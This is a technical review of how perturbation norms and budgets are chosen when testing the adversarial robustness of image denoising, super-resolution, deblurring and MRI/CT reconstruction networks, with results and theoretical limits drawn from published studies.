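*Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2024) suggests that denoisers fail because they train on a very narrow range of noise. Nearly all Gaussian noise of a given level lies in a thin shell, which the paper calls its typical set. In a 256 by 256 grayscale image, the length of the noise vector typically varies by about 0.3%. If the noise level is 25/255, a perturbation of 3/255 in the same direction as the noise lengthens the vector by 12%, which puts it far outside the shell.

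In experiments that tested perturbations in different directions, the most harmful ones pointed roughly along the existing noise, and those pointing away from it did no harm. The harmful region was similar across several networks and different images, so attacks transferred easily from one denoiser to another. For example, perturbations made for DnCNN lowered the average PSNR of SwinIR, a transformer network, from 30.4 to 29.4 dB.

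These directions support Yan and colleagues' decision to set the budget by adding the lengths of the noise and the perturbation. Adding their energies would underestimate the total noise whenever the two point the same way. But leaving the shell for one noise level cannot fully explain the failures, because Yan and colleagues' networks were trained on every level up to 25/255 and still failed within that range.

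Ning and colleagues defend denoisers by training them on a wider range of noise samples, and report better robustness and slightly better ordinary denoising. This does not contradict the trade-off that Krainovic and colleagues proved, which applies to the best possible linear denoisers. A trained network may fall short of the best and so have room to improve on both.

For audio, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) instead bases the perturbation budget on what listeners can hear, using the fact that loud sounds mask quieter ones. Attacks within this budget made four leading speech denoisers produce unintelligible output, even when the original recording was nearly free of noise. Larger models were not noticeably more robust. The attacks worked only on the model and recording they were computed for, unlike those on image denoisers.

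In audio, a masking limit allows a perturbation more energy where the recording would hide it and less where a listener would notice it. An l2 budget limits only the total energy, so it treats a change in a smooth sky the same as an equally large change in grass, even though the change in the sky is easier to see. A masking limit for images would suit a test of whether invisible changes to the input can ruin the output, although it would not be tied as directly to the noise level as an l2 budget is.

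## Choosing the norm and budget for super-resolution and deblurring

Tests of denoisers can tie the budget to the noise level, but most super-resolution benchmarks shrink clean photographs without adding noise, so they have no noise level to use. Researchers have instead taken their settings from classification. They limit the perturbation in l-infinity, usually to 8/255, and compute it with PGD or a multi-step version of FGSM. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, call 8/255 "a common selection" for l-infinity attacks. Papers also give a more substantial reason, that people don't notice such a change to the input.

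### Gain in super-resolution networks

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked eight networks that enlarge an image fourfold in each dimension. They tried l-infinity budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The attack took 50 steps and maximised the l2 distance between the outputs for the original and perturbed inputs.

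One of the networks was EDSR, a large convolutional model. On Set5, a set of five test pictures, an attack at 8/255 gave a PSNR of 41.37 dB between the original and perturbed inputs, but only 17.05 dB between the two outputs. The RMS change was therefore about 2.2/255 in the input and 36/255 in the output, a gain of

$$10^{(41.37-17.05)/20}\approx16.$$

(The input change was well below 8/255 because the attack left much of its budget unused.)

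This gain is a ratio of RMS changes. The output has 16 times as many pixel values as the input, so the ratio of l2 norms is four times larger, about 66. RMS gives a fairer comparison across enlargement factors. For example, copying each input pixel into a 4 by 4 block gives an RMS gain of 1 but an l2 gain of 4.

Choi and colleagues also tested bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula that computes each new pixel value from 16 nearby ones. It was the only method whose output did not deteriorate much more than its input. In the most common version of the formula, the absolute values of the 16 weights add up to at most 1.56. Changing input values by up to 8/255 can therefore change an output value by at most 12.5/255, so no attack within that limit can reduce the PSNR between the original and attacked outputs below 26.2 dB. However, bicubic interpolation produces blurrier enlargements of ordinary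 pictures.

The table gives the PSNR between each network's clean and attacked outputs on BSD100, a set of 100 photographs, at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Output PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 26.66 dB |
| CARN | 1.1 | 19.40 dB |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 19.19 dB |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 15.02 dB |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 15.89 dB |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 14.59 dB |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 9.57 dB |
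| EDSR | 43.1 | 16.14 dB |

The three smallest networks were the most stable, but training also matters. ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure but differ by 5 dB because ESRGAN was trained for realistic texture.

The budget applies to the small input because that is the file an attacker can alter, whereas users look at the enlarged output. Damage also spreads during enlargement. When Choi and colleagues perturbed only the central quarter of each input, the PSNR of ESRGAN's output outside that region was below 30 dB in all but one test.

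### What an unnoticed change can justify

A change that people don't notice leaves an image's correct label the same, so a classifier's output should stay the same too. Super-resolution has no such label, and the network's output should change somewhat when its input does. For super-resolution, the fact that a perturbation is invisible therefore shows only that an attack could get past someone who inspects the input, which matters for security but not for reliability.

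The evidence that people cannot see these changes is also mixed. Choi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb, taken from a paper on image encryption, that two images look identical if their PSNR is above 30 dB. Every perturbation within 8/255 passes this check because its PSNR is at least 30.1 dB. *RefSR-Adv* requires 35 dB instead. In its tests, perturbations of up to 16/255 had PSNRs of 31 to 32 dB, which is enough for the 30 dB rule but not the 35 dB one, so the choice between these rules of thumb can double the budget.

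*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares 8/255 perturbations with ordinary edits using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual distance. The average distance was 0.067 for the perturbations, 0.006 for a nearly lossless JPEG re-encoding and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The perturbation was visible on close inspection in a minority of images, so the paper does not call it invisible.

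Visibility also depends on the perturbation's pattern. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues restricted attacks to either coarse or fine patterns, both with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Fine patterns worked well against super-resolution networks. Coarse patterns could also damage EDSR's output, but they left clearly visible marks on the input. The l-infinity norm does not measure this difference in visibility.

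Huang and colleagues asked 60 people to compare the quality of ten pairs of small images, each with an original and a perturbed version. Participants could not decide which was better in 44% of comparisons, chose the perturbed image in 29%, and chose the original in 27%, so the attack did not make the inputs look worse. This does not show that the change was invisible, because two images can look different and still seem equally good. For the enlarged outputs, participants preferred the unattacked version 84% of the time.

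### Inputs that fit more than one picture

Shrinking a photograph discards detail, so different photographs can produce nearly the same small image. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ are two photographs, and $A$ shrinks them. If

$$\|Ax-Ax'\|_\infty\le2\varepsilon,$$

an attacker can turn both small images into the same picture, halfway between them. The network returns one output for that picture, which must differ from $x$ or $x'$ by at least half the distance between the two. No network can avoid this error.

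For example, suppose $A$ averages each 4 by 4 block of pixels. Changing one pixel in a block from black to white raises the average by 1/16, or just under 16/255. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can therefore give the network the same input for two photographs that differ in one pixel per block, black in the first and white in the second. The RMS difference between the photographs is 0.25, so the output's PSNR is at most 18.1 dB against at least one of them. Real photographs rarely differ in this way, so the example is a poor guide to typical errors. But it shows that a low PSNR under attack can result from the task and the budget instead of a fault in the network.

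To check a budget by the same reasoning, a tester can collect pairs of pictures that differ in an important detail, such as one digit on a number plate, and shrink them. The budget should be less than half the smallest distance between the two shrunken pictures in any pair. As with distances between classes, this check can rule out a budget but cannot justify one.

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove a related result about gain. They consider any degradation that cannot be reversed exactly and any network that always gives the same output for the same input. They then compare two sets of pairs: the network's outputs with their inputs, and real photographs with their degraded versions. If $W$ is the statistical distance between these sets, then

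$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\ \ge\ \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}}-m_2,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants that depend on the problem. A small $W$ means that the outputs look natural and fit their inputs. As $W$ approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant, which is the upper limit on gain, grows without bound. Many sharp pictures fit each small image, but the network can return only one. To reproduce the full variety of real pictures, it has to make very different choices for nearly identical inputs.

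The theorem gives no numerical limit for a particular network, and it concerns the worst pair of inputs rather than the average pair. However, Ohayon and colleagues also tested popular super-resolution networks and found that a smaller $W$ was associated with worse average robustness.

Sharp and faithful outputs can therefore require high gain, but this does not make every failure acceptable. Under attack, most of the networks in the 2019 tests produced fingerprint-like patterns that could not pass for a plausible alternative photograph. A tester can distinguish such artifacts from plausible alternatives by shrinking the attacked output and comparing it with the attacked input. If they match and the output looks natural, the output is a different but defensible reconstruction.

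Some plausible-looking outputs are still dangerous. With a budget of 16/255, Choi and colleagues made ESRGAN turn the number 87 on a scorecard into 89, and all 20 observers read it as 89. In another test, they perturbed a video frame of a man with open eyes to make the output resemble a neighbouring frame in which his eyes were half closed. Ten of 20 observers saw closed eyes in the output, although the perturbed input still looked more like the original frame than the target.

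### Attacks through a reference picture

In reference-based super-resolution, *RefSR-Adv* perturbs only the reference image, from which the networks copy texture. The attack would therefore succeed even if a system verified the low-resolution input with a digital signature. The table shows the output PSNR against the ground truth for four networks on CUFED5, a standard dataset for this task. The last column shows the paper's measure of stealthiness, the PSNR between the original and perturbed reference images.

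| Budget | TTSR | MASA | DATSR | SSMTF | Reference PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.40 | 24.65 | 27.76 | 28.13 | – |
| 2/255 | 24.36 | 23.35 | 23.77 | 24.87 | 46.5–48.1 |
| 4/255 | 23.02 | 21.58 | 19.98 | 21.72 | 40.9–42.4 |
| 8/255 | 21.84 | 19.69 | 17.12 | 18.88 | 35.7–37.0 |
| 16/255 | 20.85 | 18.86 | 15.85 | 17.29 | 31.0–32.1 |

The paper recommends 8/255 as the best balance between damage and stealth. That is reasonable for an attacker, but a tester cannot use it to decide how much robustness a network should have. The budget also affects which network looks best. SSMTF leads at 0 and 2/255, and TTSR leads from 4/255 upwards. DATSR loses more at 2/255 than TTSR does at 8/255.

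*RefSR-Adv* attributes the difference to how the networks process the reference. TTSR and MASA first reduce its resolution, which smooths away part of the perturbation, while DATSR and SSMTF use it at full resolution. Attacks were also more damaging when the reference closely resembled the scene, because the networks then copied more from it. Random noise at 8/255 lowered the PSNR by at most 0.2 dB, so these results apply more to deliberate attacks than to accidental disturbances.

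The visibility argument is particularly weak here because, according to the paper, users rarely see the reference. An attacker who can replace it therefore has no need to stay within 8/255 and could supply a different picture altogether. A useful pass mark would be the quality the network reaches without any reference, because below that level the reference makes the output worse.

### Arbitrary enlargement factors

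Some newer networks can enlarge a picture by any factor. LIIF, on which many of them build, turns the small image into a function that takes a position and returns a colour. Attacking it through the full output takes a lot of computation at large factors. Huang and colleagues' attack avoids this by dividing the output into as many blocks as the small image has pixels and measuring the change at four random positions in each.

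One perturbation damaged the output at every enlargement tested. On BSD100, the PSNR between LIIF's clean and attacked outputs was 17.85 dB at a factor of 2, 16.62 dB at 4 and 17.75 dB at 30. Even at a factor of 1.01, which adds only a few pixels, the PSNR was down to 27.10 dB, which corresponds to a gain of about 3.7. At 1.5, the gain was about 9.

The next table shows how the budget affects the results for fourfold enlargement. The visibility score comes from a model of the smallest differences that people notice, and higher scores mean a more visible change. The gains are calculated from the two PSNR columns.

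| Stated budget | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | RMS gain | Visibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 54.75 dB | 35.77 dB | 8.9 | 1.12 |
| 2/255 | 49.15 dB | 27.14 dB | 12.6 | 1.38 |
| 4/255 | 43.77 dB | 20.36 dB | 14.8 | 2.19 |
| 8/255 | 38.36 dB | 16.62 dB | 12.2 | 3.79 |
| 16/255 | 32.52 dB | 14.63 dB | 7.8 | 7.07 |

The gain is highest at 4/255 and then falls, probably because the output is already so badly damaged that it can't get much worse. Testing only at 16/255 would make the network look about half as sensitive as it is at 4/255. Krainovic and colleagues reported that gain stays roughly constant across budgets for l2 attacks, but these results show that their rule is only a rough guide here.

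The stated budgets for LIIF may also be twice the real ones, because LIIF stores pixel values from −1 to 1, and a budget of 8/255 on that scale is only 4/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The input PSNRs fit this explanation. At a stated budget of 1/255, LIIF's input PSNR was 54.75 dB, just above 54.2 dB, the minimum for a true budget of 0.5/255. Another network, CiaoSR, had input PSNRs of about 32.5 dB at a stated 8/255, which is too low for a true budget of 4/255. If CiaoSR was attacked at the full 8/255 and LIIF at half that, part of CiaoSR's worse performance comes from the larger budget. Papers should state the pixel scale next to the budget.

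Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy on later tasks, which can provide a pass mark that PSNR lacks. The network fails if the later task is less accurate on the enlarged image than on the small one. A face detector was 56% accurate on unenlarged small images, 77% on LIIF's enlargements and 20% on its enlargements of attacked images. For text recognition, the corresponding figures were 42.5%, 43.4% and 26.4%. A fair comparison would also need the detector's accuracy on the attacked small images, which the paper does not give.

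### Deblurring

Deblurring also needs some gain, because blur weakens fine detail and the network has to strengthen it again. The Wiener filter, the classical linear method, shows how much. Suppose the blur multiplies a pattern of some frequency by $b$, and let $r$ be the ratio of noise power to image power at that frequency. The filter multiplies the blurred pattern by

$$\frac{b}{b^2+r},\qquad\text{which is at most}\qquad\frac{1}{2\sqrt r}.$$

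If $r=0.001$, the gain can reach about 16, as high as EDSR's gain under attack. The l2 norm suits this calculation because a perturbation has the same energy whether summed over pixels or frequencies. Even so, the main tests of deblurring networks use l-infinity.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* (Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller, 2022) tested four networks at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. Two are blind, meaning they receive only the blurred image. The other two also receive the exact blur kernel. The table gives the PSNR against the ground truth for face images.

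| Network | Knows the blur | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeblurGANv2 | no | 27.13 | 5.65 | 5.36 | 5.23 |
| MPRNet | no | 26.81 | 11.29 | 8.88 | 8.58 |
| Deep Wiener | yes | 22.91 | 11.65 | 10.12 | 9.10 |
| Learned gradient descent | yes | 26.98 | 24.13 | 22.67 | 21.43 |

A plain mid-grey image always scores at least 6.0 dB, since none of its pixel values can be wrong by more than 0.5. DeblurGANv2 scored below 6.0 dB even at the smallest budget. The three budgets give almost the same result for this network, so finding where it starts to fail would require smaller ones.

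The score of the learned gradient descent network may be too high. The network refines its output over many rounds, and Gandikota and colleagues computed the attack on a version with 10 rounds but tested it on one with 50. An attack computed on the 50-round version might have done more damage.

They also tried to make the networks produce a chosen picture. At 4/255, the attack made the blind networks turn a woman into a baby and an elephant into a tiger. MPRNet's outputs for the attacked faces had a PSNR of 26.80 dB against the chosen target, compared with 26.81 dB against the true images without an attack. The networks that were given the blur resisted such large changes of content, but in one test on a speed-limit sign, the deep Wiener network produced a "90" instead of a "30" at 12/255.

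At the same budget, networks that used a known blur were easier to attack when the blur was heavier. This would be expected if a heavily blurred input is consistent with more sharp images than a lightly blurred one. Tests in two papers that both use a budget of 4/255 may therefore differ considerably in difficulty, so papers should report the amount of blur along with the budget.

### Adversarial training for deblurring

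Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, tested Restormer and two simplified relatives, Baseline and NAFNet. They used GoPro, a set of 3,214 blurred photographs with sharp versions from a high-speed camera. For adversarial training, they perturbed half of each batch using FGSM at 8/255. The table gives PSNR against the ground truth, and the PGD attacks also use 8/255.

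| Network | Training | Unperturbed | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | ordinary | 31.99 | 11.41 | 9.04 | 7.58 |
| Restormer | adversarial | 30.25 | 24.50 | 23.50 | 21.58 |
| Baseline | ordinary | 32.48 | 10.15 | 8.71 | 7.85 |
| Baseline | adversarial | 30.37 | 15.47 | 13.75 | 12.24 |
| NAFNet | ordinary | 32.87 | 10.27 | 8.66 | 5.95 |
| NAFNet | adversarial | 29.91 | 15.76 | 13.91 | 12.73 |

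CosPGD, an attack with a different pixel weighting, gave similar results in most cases.

Adversarial training lowered Restormer's PSNR on unperturbed photographs by 1.7 dB, which is about a 50% increase in squared error, but raised its PSNR under the 20-step attack by 14 dB. NAFNet lost 3.0 dB on unperturbed photographs, nearly doubling its squared error, and gained only 6.8 dB under attack. Every score was still falling between 10 and 20 steps, so the worst-case scores are lower than those in the table. A smaller training budget might reduce the drop in PSNR on unperturbed photographs, but Agnihotri and colleagues trained only at 8/255.

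The networks are also vulnerable at a smaller budget. At 2/255, five steps of CosPGD reduced NAFNet's PSNR from 32.87 to 18.46 dB and Baseline's from 32.48 to 16.99 dB. NAFNet had a higher PSNR than Baseline under this attack but a lower one under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

Changing the network's design also helped. A variant of Baseline with simpler attention and a different activation function (ReLU) reached 10.29 dB under the 20-step attack without adversarial training, better than any of the three ordinary networks. With adversarial training, it reached 21.84 dB, slightly above Restormer. But its outputs were blurry, and a network that deblurs less will amplify perturbations less.

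### Rain, haze and snow

Work on removing weather effects uses smaller budgets. Frants and Again (2025), in *Quaternion-Hadamard Network*, attacked published networks with one FGSM step at 2 grey levels (2/255), or with five or ten steps at 5 grey levels. They were testing a defence that cleans the input first, but their results for the undefended networks show how differently the tasks respond. The table gives PSNR against the ground truth for one architecture attacked on all three tasks.

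| Task | Unperturbed | 2/255, 1 step | 5/255, 5 steps | 5/255, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain removal | 25.9 | 25.2 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Haze removal | 29.3 | 22.6 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Snow removal | 26.7 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

At 2/255, rain removal lost only 0.7 dB, while haze removal lost 6.7 dB and snow removal 5.5 dB. Haze lowers contrast, and a network that restores the contrast also amplifies the perturbation, which is likely one reason for the loss on hazy pictures. We cannot tell from the table how much of the further decline comes from the larger budget, because the number of steps increased too. Results also varied between networks for the same task. Another snow-removal network, OKNet, fell from 29.1 to 12.4 dB after a single step at 2/255, so finding the budget at which it begins to fail would require testing smaller ones.

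## Choosing the norm and budget for reconstruction from indirect measurements

An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies as a set of complex numbers called k-space, and a computed tomography (CT) scanner records X-ray projections from different directions. A reconstruction method turns these measurements into an image. Hospitals shorten MRI scans to save time and CT scans to limit radiation, so the measurement $y=Ax+z$ often has far fewer values than the image has pixels. In one MRI test described below, the methods had to recover 102,400 pixels from 17,178 frequencies. Such data generally do not determine the image uniquely, even without noise (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021, *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*). The method has to supply the missing information from assumptions about what images look like, or from training.

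### Perturbing the measurement

A tester could add the perturbation to the measurement, to the true image before a simulated scan, or to the rough image that many reconstruction networks take as input. The measurement is the natural choice because disturbances enter there. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, note that coil failures, magnet drift and patient movement disturb an MRI scanner's data, even though the scanner is a closed system with no attacker.

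Perturbing the true image changes the correct answer. If the image changes from $x$ to $x+r$, the scanner records $A(x+r)$, and a perfect method would return $x+r$. A test that still treats $x$ as correct counts that output as an error, even if $r$ is a small lesion that the method should show.

An image budget also gives the wrong budget for the measurement. A change $r$ of fixed length has a large effect on the data in directions that the scanner records strongly and almost none in directions that it records weakly. Scanner noise is no smaller in the weak directions, and a reconstruction method has to amplify the data most there, so the image budget excludes some of the most harmful noise. This problem disappears in idealised single-coil MRI, because the Fourier transform preserves length. It matters for CT and for multi-coil MRI, where one faulty coil can produce data that no image would.

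Perturbing the network's input image allows changes that no measurement error could cause. A common way to make this image is to set all the missing frequencies to zero. Perturbing its pixels can then add content at frequencies the scanner never recorded. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) criticises an earlier CT study because its perturbations did not correspond to noise in the measurements.

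Both papers measure the budget as an l2 length relative to the length of the measurement:

$$\rho=\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|Ax\|_2}.$$

The l2 norm suits Gaussian noise here, as it does in denoising. The budget should be a fraction of the measurements' l2 norm, because the scale of raw scanner data is arbitrary. A budget of 1% corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB.

A budget set at a small percentage of the measurement's norm can still allow a large disturbance to fine detail. Coarse patterns usually hold most of the energy in an MRI measurement, so a 1% perturbation may be larger than the entire signal recorded at the finest scale. A tester should therefore also compare the budget with the scanner's noise.

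### Are networks less stable than classical methods?

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested four MRI networks and two CT networks. Their attack looked for

$$\max_r\;\tfrac12\|f(Ax+Ar)-p\|_2^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2,$$

where $p$ is either the ground truth or the clean output, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large perturbations.

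"On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI" concludes that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstruction methods. For a network called Deep MRI, an invisible change to the image produced false structures that a doctor could take for real ones. A larger but still almost invisible change made the output nearly unrecognisable. For another network, AUTOMAP, perturbing the measurement directly made a small heart drawn on a brain scan gradually vanish from the output. The same perturbations did not affect a classical method based on sparsity.

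The penalty makes these results hard to compare across networks. Suppose a network responds linearly, $p$ is the clean output, and the largest gain from $r$ to the output is $G$. Along the direction of largest gain, the objective equals $\tfrac12(G^2-\lambda)\|r\|_2^2$. The best perturbation is therefore zero if $G^2$ is below $\lambda$, but if $G^2$ is above $\lambda$, the objective grows without limit and the size of the perturbation depends on when the attack stops. Antun and colleagues produced their series of perturbations for Deep MRI by stopping the search early.

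Genzel and colleagues fixed the budget instead and perturbed the measurement:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|f(Ax+\delta)-x\|_2.$$

They ran PGD from several random starting points and kept the worst result. They also attacked a classical method, total-variation (TV) minimisation, which fits an image to the data while keeping variation between neighbouring pixels as low as possible. To get gradients for it, they wrote out the steps of its solver like the layers of a network.

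More than 25 networks were trained with random Gaussian noise of varying strength added to the measurements. Some networks cleaned up a rough image, some learned the whole reconstruction from measurements to image, and some, called ItNet, alternated between cleaning the image and adjusting it to fit the measurements.

| Images and measurement | Values recorded | Unknowns | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
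| One-dimensional signals, random combinations | 100 | 256 | networks at least as robust as TV overall |
| MNIST digits, random combinations | 300 | 784 | networks clearly better |
| Artificial ellipses, MRI | 10,941 | 65,536 | similar errors; network errors almost invisible up to 3% noise |
| Artificial ellipses, CT | 21,780 | 65,536 | similar errors; network errors almost invisible up to 1% noise |
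| Knee scans, MRI | 17,178 | 102,400 | networks better, even without noise |

TV had some advantages in this comparison. The one-dimensional signals were piecewise constant, which is ideal for TV, and Genzel and colleagues tuned it to each noise level. The gap between random and worst-case noise was about the same for TV as for the networks.

Attacking the classical method made the biggest difference to the conclusion. Antun and colleagues had tested their classical method only on perturbations computed for networks, which cannot show how it responds to its own worst-case perturbations. The fixed budget allowed the methods' errors to be compared at equal noise levels.

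Adding noise during training also affected robustness. Genzel and colleagues trained two versions of ItNet on the MNIST task, one with noise and one without. On a test digit, the error of the version trained without noise rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise, while the other version's error did not. In the CT task, a network trained with noise also did clearly better at 1%.

A network can lack this protection even when it is trained on real, noisy scans. Researchers often compute the ground truth from a full scan, then delete frequencies from the same scan to create the network's input. The input and target then contain the same noise and match exactly, so training the network on them does not push its gain down. Adding fresh noise to the input alone, as in the jittering used for denoisers, removes this match.

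However, missing noise in training cannot fully explain the earlier failures. Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier study had not been trained with noise, but Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data included white noise in the frequencies. That noise may have been too weak, or the network's design may have been at fault. The later results undermine the general claim that networks are less stable than classical methods, but they do not show that the earlier results were wrong about AUTOMAP or Deep MRI, because the two studies used different networks.

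Darestani and colleagues reached a similar view using 15-coil knee scans at fourfold acceleration. They tested four methods on ten images: a U-net, a stronger network called VarNet, an untrained network fitted separately to each scan, and l1 minimisation, which favours images with few large wavelet coefficients. They computed perturbations for each method and applied them to all four. Each method was vulnerable to the perturbations made for it. Those made for the U-net had a fairly mild effect on l1 minimisation, and vice versa.

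In Darestani and colleagues' plots, the untrained network looks slightly more robust than the U-net and l1 minimisation, and VarNet slightly less. They warn against ranking the methods from these plots, because the attack may have found the worst perturbation for one method and missed it for another. The same caution applies to Genzel and colleagues' comparison, where the attack on TV had to use a shortened version of the solver.

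Classical methods can be vulnerable even when they have proofs of robustness. Under conditions on the image and the scanner, a typical guarantee for TV limits the error from a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ to $C\varepsilon$ for some constant $C$. If $C$ is 10, a perturbation of 1% may still cause an error of about 10%.

### Inserting false details

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) drew a short white line in the middle of each reconstruction, then searched for a perturbation that would make the network reproduce this false detail while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The budget was $10^{-6}$ in l-infinity, applied to the real parts of the k-space values.

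The table gives the average difference between the original and perturbed versions of each image, before and after reconstruction. The "before" images are plain inverse Fourier transforms of the data. The relative error is the RMS difference divided by a measure of the image's overall magnitude.

| Network and scans | PSNR before | PSNR after | Relative error before | Relative error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
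| U-net, single-coil knee | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| U-net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| U-net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The relative error grew roughly tenfold or more in every row. The damage often spread well beyond the line. In some knee scans the shape of the joint changed, and some brain scans showed folds that did not exist.

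Raw values in this dataset are very small, so a budget of $10^{-6}$ is hard to judge without knowing the l2 norm of the measurement. A cap on each value also lets the total perturbation grow with the number of coils. Fifteen coils allow a perturbation with nearly four times the l2 norm that one coil allows, which may partly explain why multi-coil scans seemed more vulnerable.

The published algorithm also clips the real parts of the perturbed data to between 0 and 1, as if they were pixel values. Real parts of k-space values can be negative, so this step, if implemented as written, could change the data by much more than the budget. The high PSNRs before reconstruction suggest that the measured perturbations did not include such a change.

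Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such false details, but they tested only optimised perturbations. Genzel and colleagues found that random noise did not harm their networks at levels where an attack caused visible artefacts. The 2026 study also did not attack a classical method. It used TV only to check for tampering, by comparing TV's output with the network's. The resulting scores for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely.

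A stable reconstruction is not enough to protect an automated diagnosis. Genzel and colleagues connected a digit classifier to several reconstruction methods and attacked the whole chain. With both TV and networks, accuracy was almost perfect at small budgets but fell to zero as the budget grew. The reconstructed digits that they show were still easy to read, but the classifier's decision boundary made the chain vulnerable, as is usual in classification.

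### Error that no method can avoid

Some of the error under attack comes from the scanner rather than the reconstruction method. As in the super-resolution example, if two plausible images differ by $h$ and their measurements by at most $2\varepsilon$, an attacker can make the measurements identical and force an error of at least $\|h\|_2/2$ on one of the images.

Let $s=\|Ah\|_2/\|h\|_2$ be the strength with which the scanner registers the difference. If plausible images can differ in this way by a large enough amount, the unavoidable error is

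$$\frac{\varepsilon}{s}.$$

If $s=0.05$, a 1% perturbation can force a 20% error, assuming the image and its measurement have about the same norm. If $s=0$, the scanner does not register the difference, so the error is possible without any perturbation.

Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, give the general form of this limit from classical theory. For a set $M$ of possible images, the worst-case error of any method is at least

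$$\sup\{\|x\|_2 : x\in M,\ \|Ax\|_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

If $M$ contains $-x$ whenever it contains $x$, this follows from applying the same argument to $x$ and $-x$.

The limit depends on which data the scanner collects. Genzel and colleagues' main knee tests sampled k-space along lines through its centre. When they switched to the parallel lines of the original fastMRI challenge, both TV and a network produced line-shaped artefacts under attack, even though the scan recorded about 23% of the frequencies instead of 17%. The parallel pattern captures vertical features less well. A 2% budget can be a harder test with one sampling pattern than with another, so papers should report the pattern with the budget.

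Classical methods cannot escape the limit either. Auras and colleagues consider methods that minimise $\tfrac12\|Au-y\|_2^2+R(u)$ over images $u$, where $R$ is any convex penalty. If the measurements $y_1$ and $y_2$ lead to the outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$, then

$$\|Au_1-Au_2\|_2\le\|y_1-y_2\|_2.$$

Measuring the two outputs again would therefore give data that differ by no more than the original data did. The outputs themselves can still differ greatly in directions that $A$ shrinks almost to zero. Auras and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attacked reconstructions lost much of their image quality but still fitted the measurements well, which suggests that attacks exploit these directions.

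A tester can look for unavoidable error by running one method on data perturbed to attack another. In Genzel and colleagues' MRI test with ellipses, an attack on ItNet at 8% noise produced false ellipses, and TV produced the same ones from the same data because the perturbation had put them into the measurement. In Antun and colleagues' tests, the classical method reconstructed a good image from data that ruined the network's output, so the network's error on that scan was avoidable. This test helps explain a failure, but comparing two methods' robustness still requires attacking each one separately.

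The same reasoning helps to set the budget. Genzel and colleagues stopped raising the noise level once TV, attacked at that level, no longer gave acceptable images. They judged this subjectively, and a better method might give acceptable images at higher noise levels. But unlike a fixed percentage, their rule ties the budget to what a known method can achieve with the same data.

### How the shape of the set changes the best method

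Burger and colleagues compare the best linear reconstruction methods for different kinds of noise. They split an image into components, each of which the scanner multiplies by its own factor $\sigma$ (a singular value of $A$). Each method then multiplies every measured component by a gain $g$. Exact inversion uses $g=1/\sigma$, which greatly amplifies noise when $\sigma$ is small.

Write $a=\sigma g$ for the share of a component that the method keeps, so that $a=1$ means exact inversion and $a=0$ means that the method discards the component. Let $t=\delta/\sigma$ be the size of the noise after exact inversion. For random noise with standard deviation $\delta$, the best method is the Wiener filter used in deblurring, which in this notation keeps the share

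$$a=\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+t^2},$$

where $\Pi$ is the average squared size of the component across images.

Now let an attacker change every measured component by up to $\delta$. If $m$ is the component's average absolute size, the best share is

$$a=\begin{cases}1 & t\le m\\[2pt] \dfrac{\Pi-tm}{\Pi-2tm+t^2} & m<t<\Pi/m\\[6pt] 0 & t\ge\Pi/m.\end{cases}$$

The table shows both shares for a normally distributed component with $\Pi=1$, which gives $m\approx0.80$.

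| Noise after inversion, $t$ | Share kept, random noise | Share kept, attack on each component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

Shrinking a component a little always helps against random noise, but it does not always help against an attacker, because shrinking introduces an error that the attacker can add to. The robust method therefore keeps strong components whole, discards weak ones, and partly shrinks only those in a narrow range between them.

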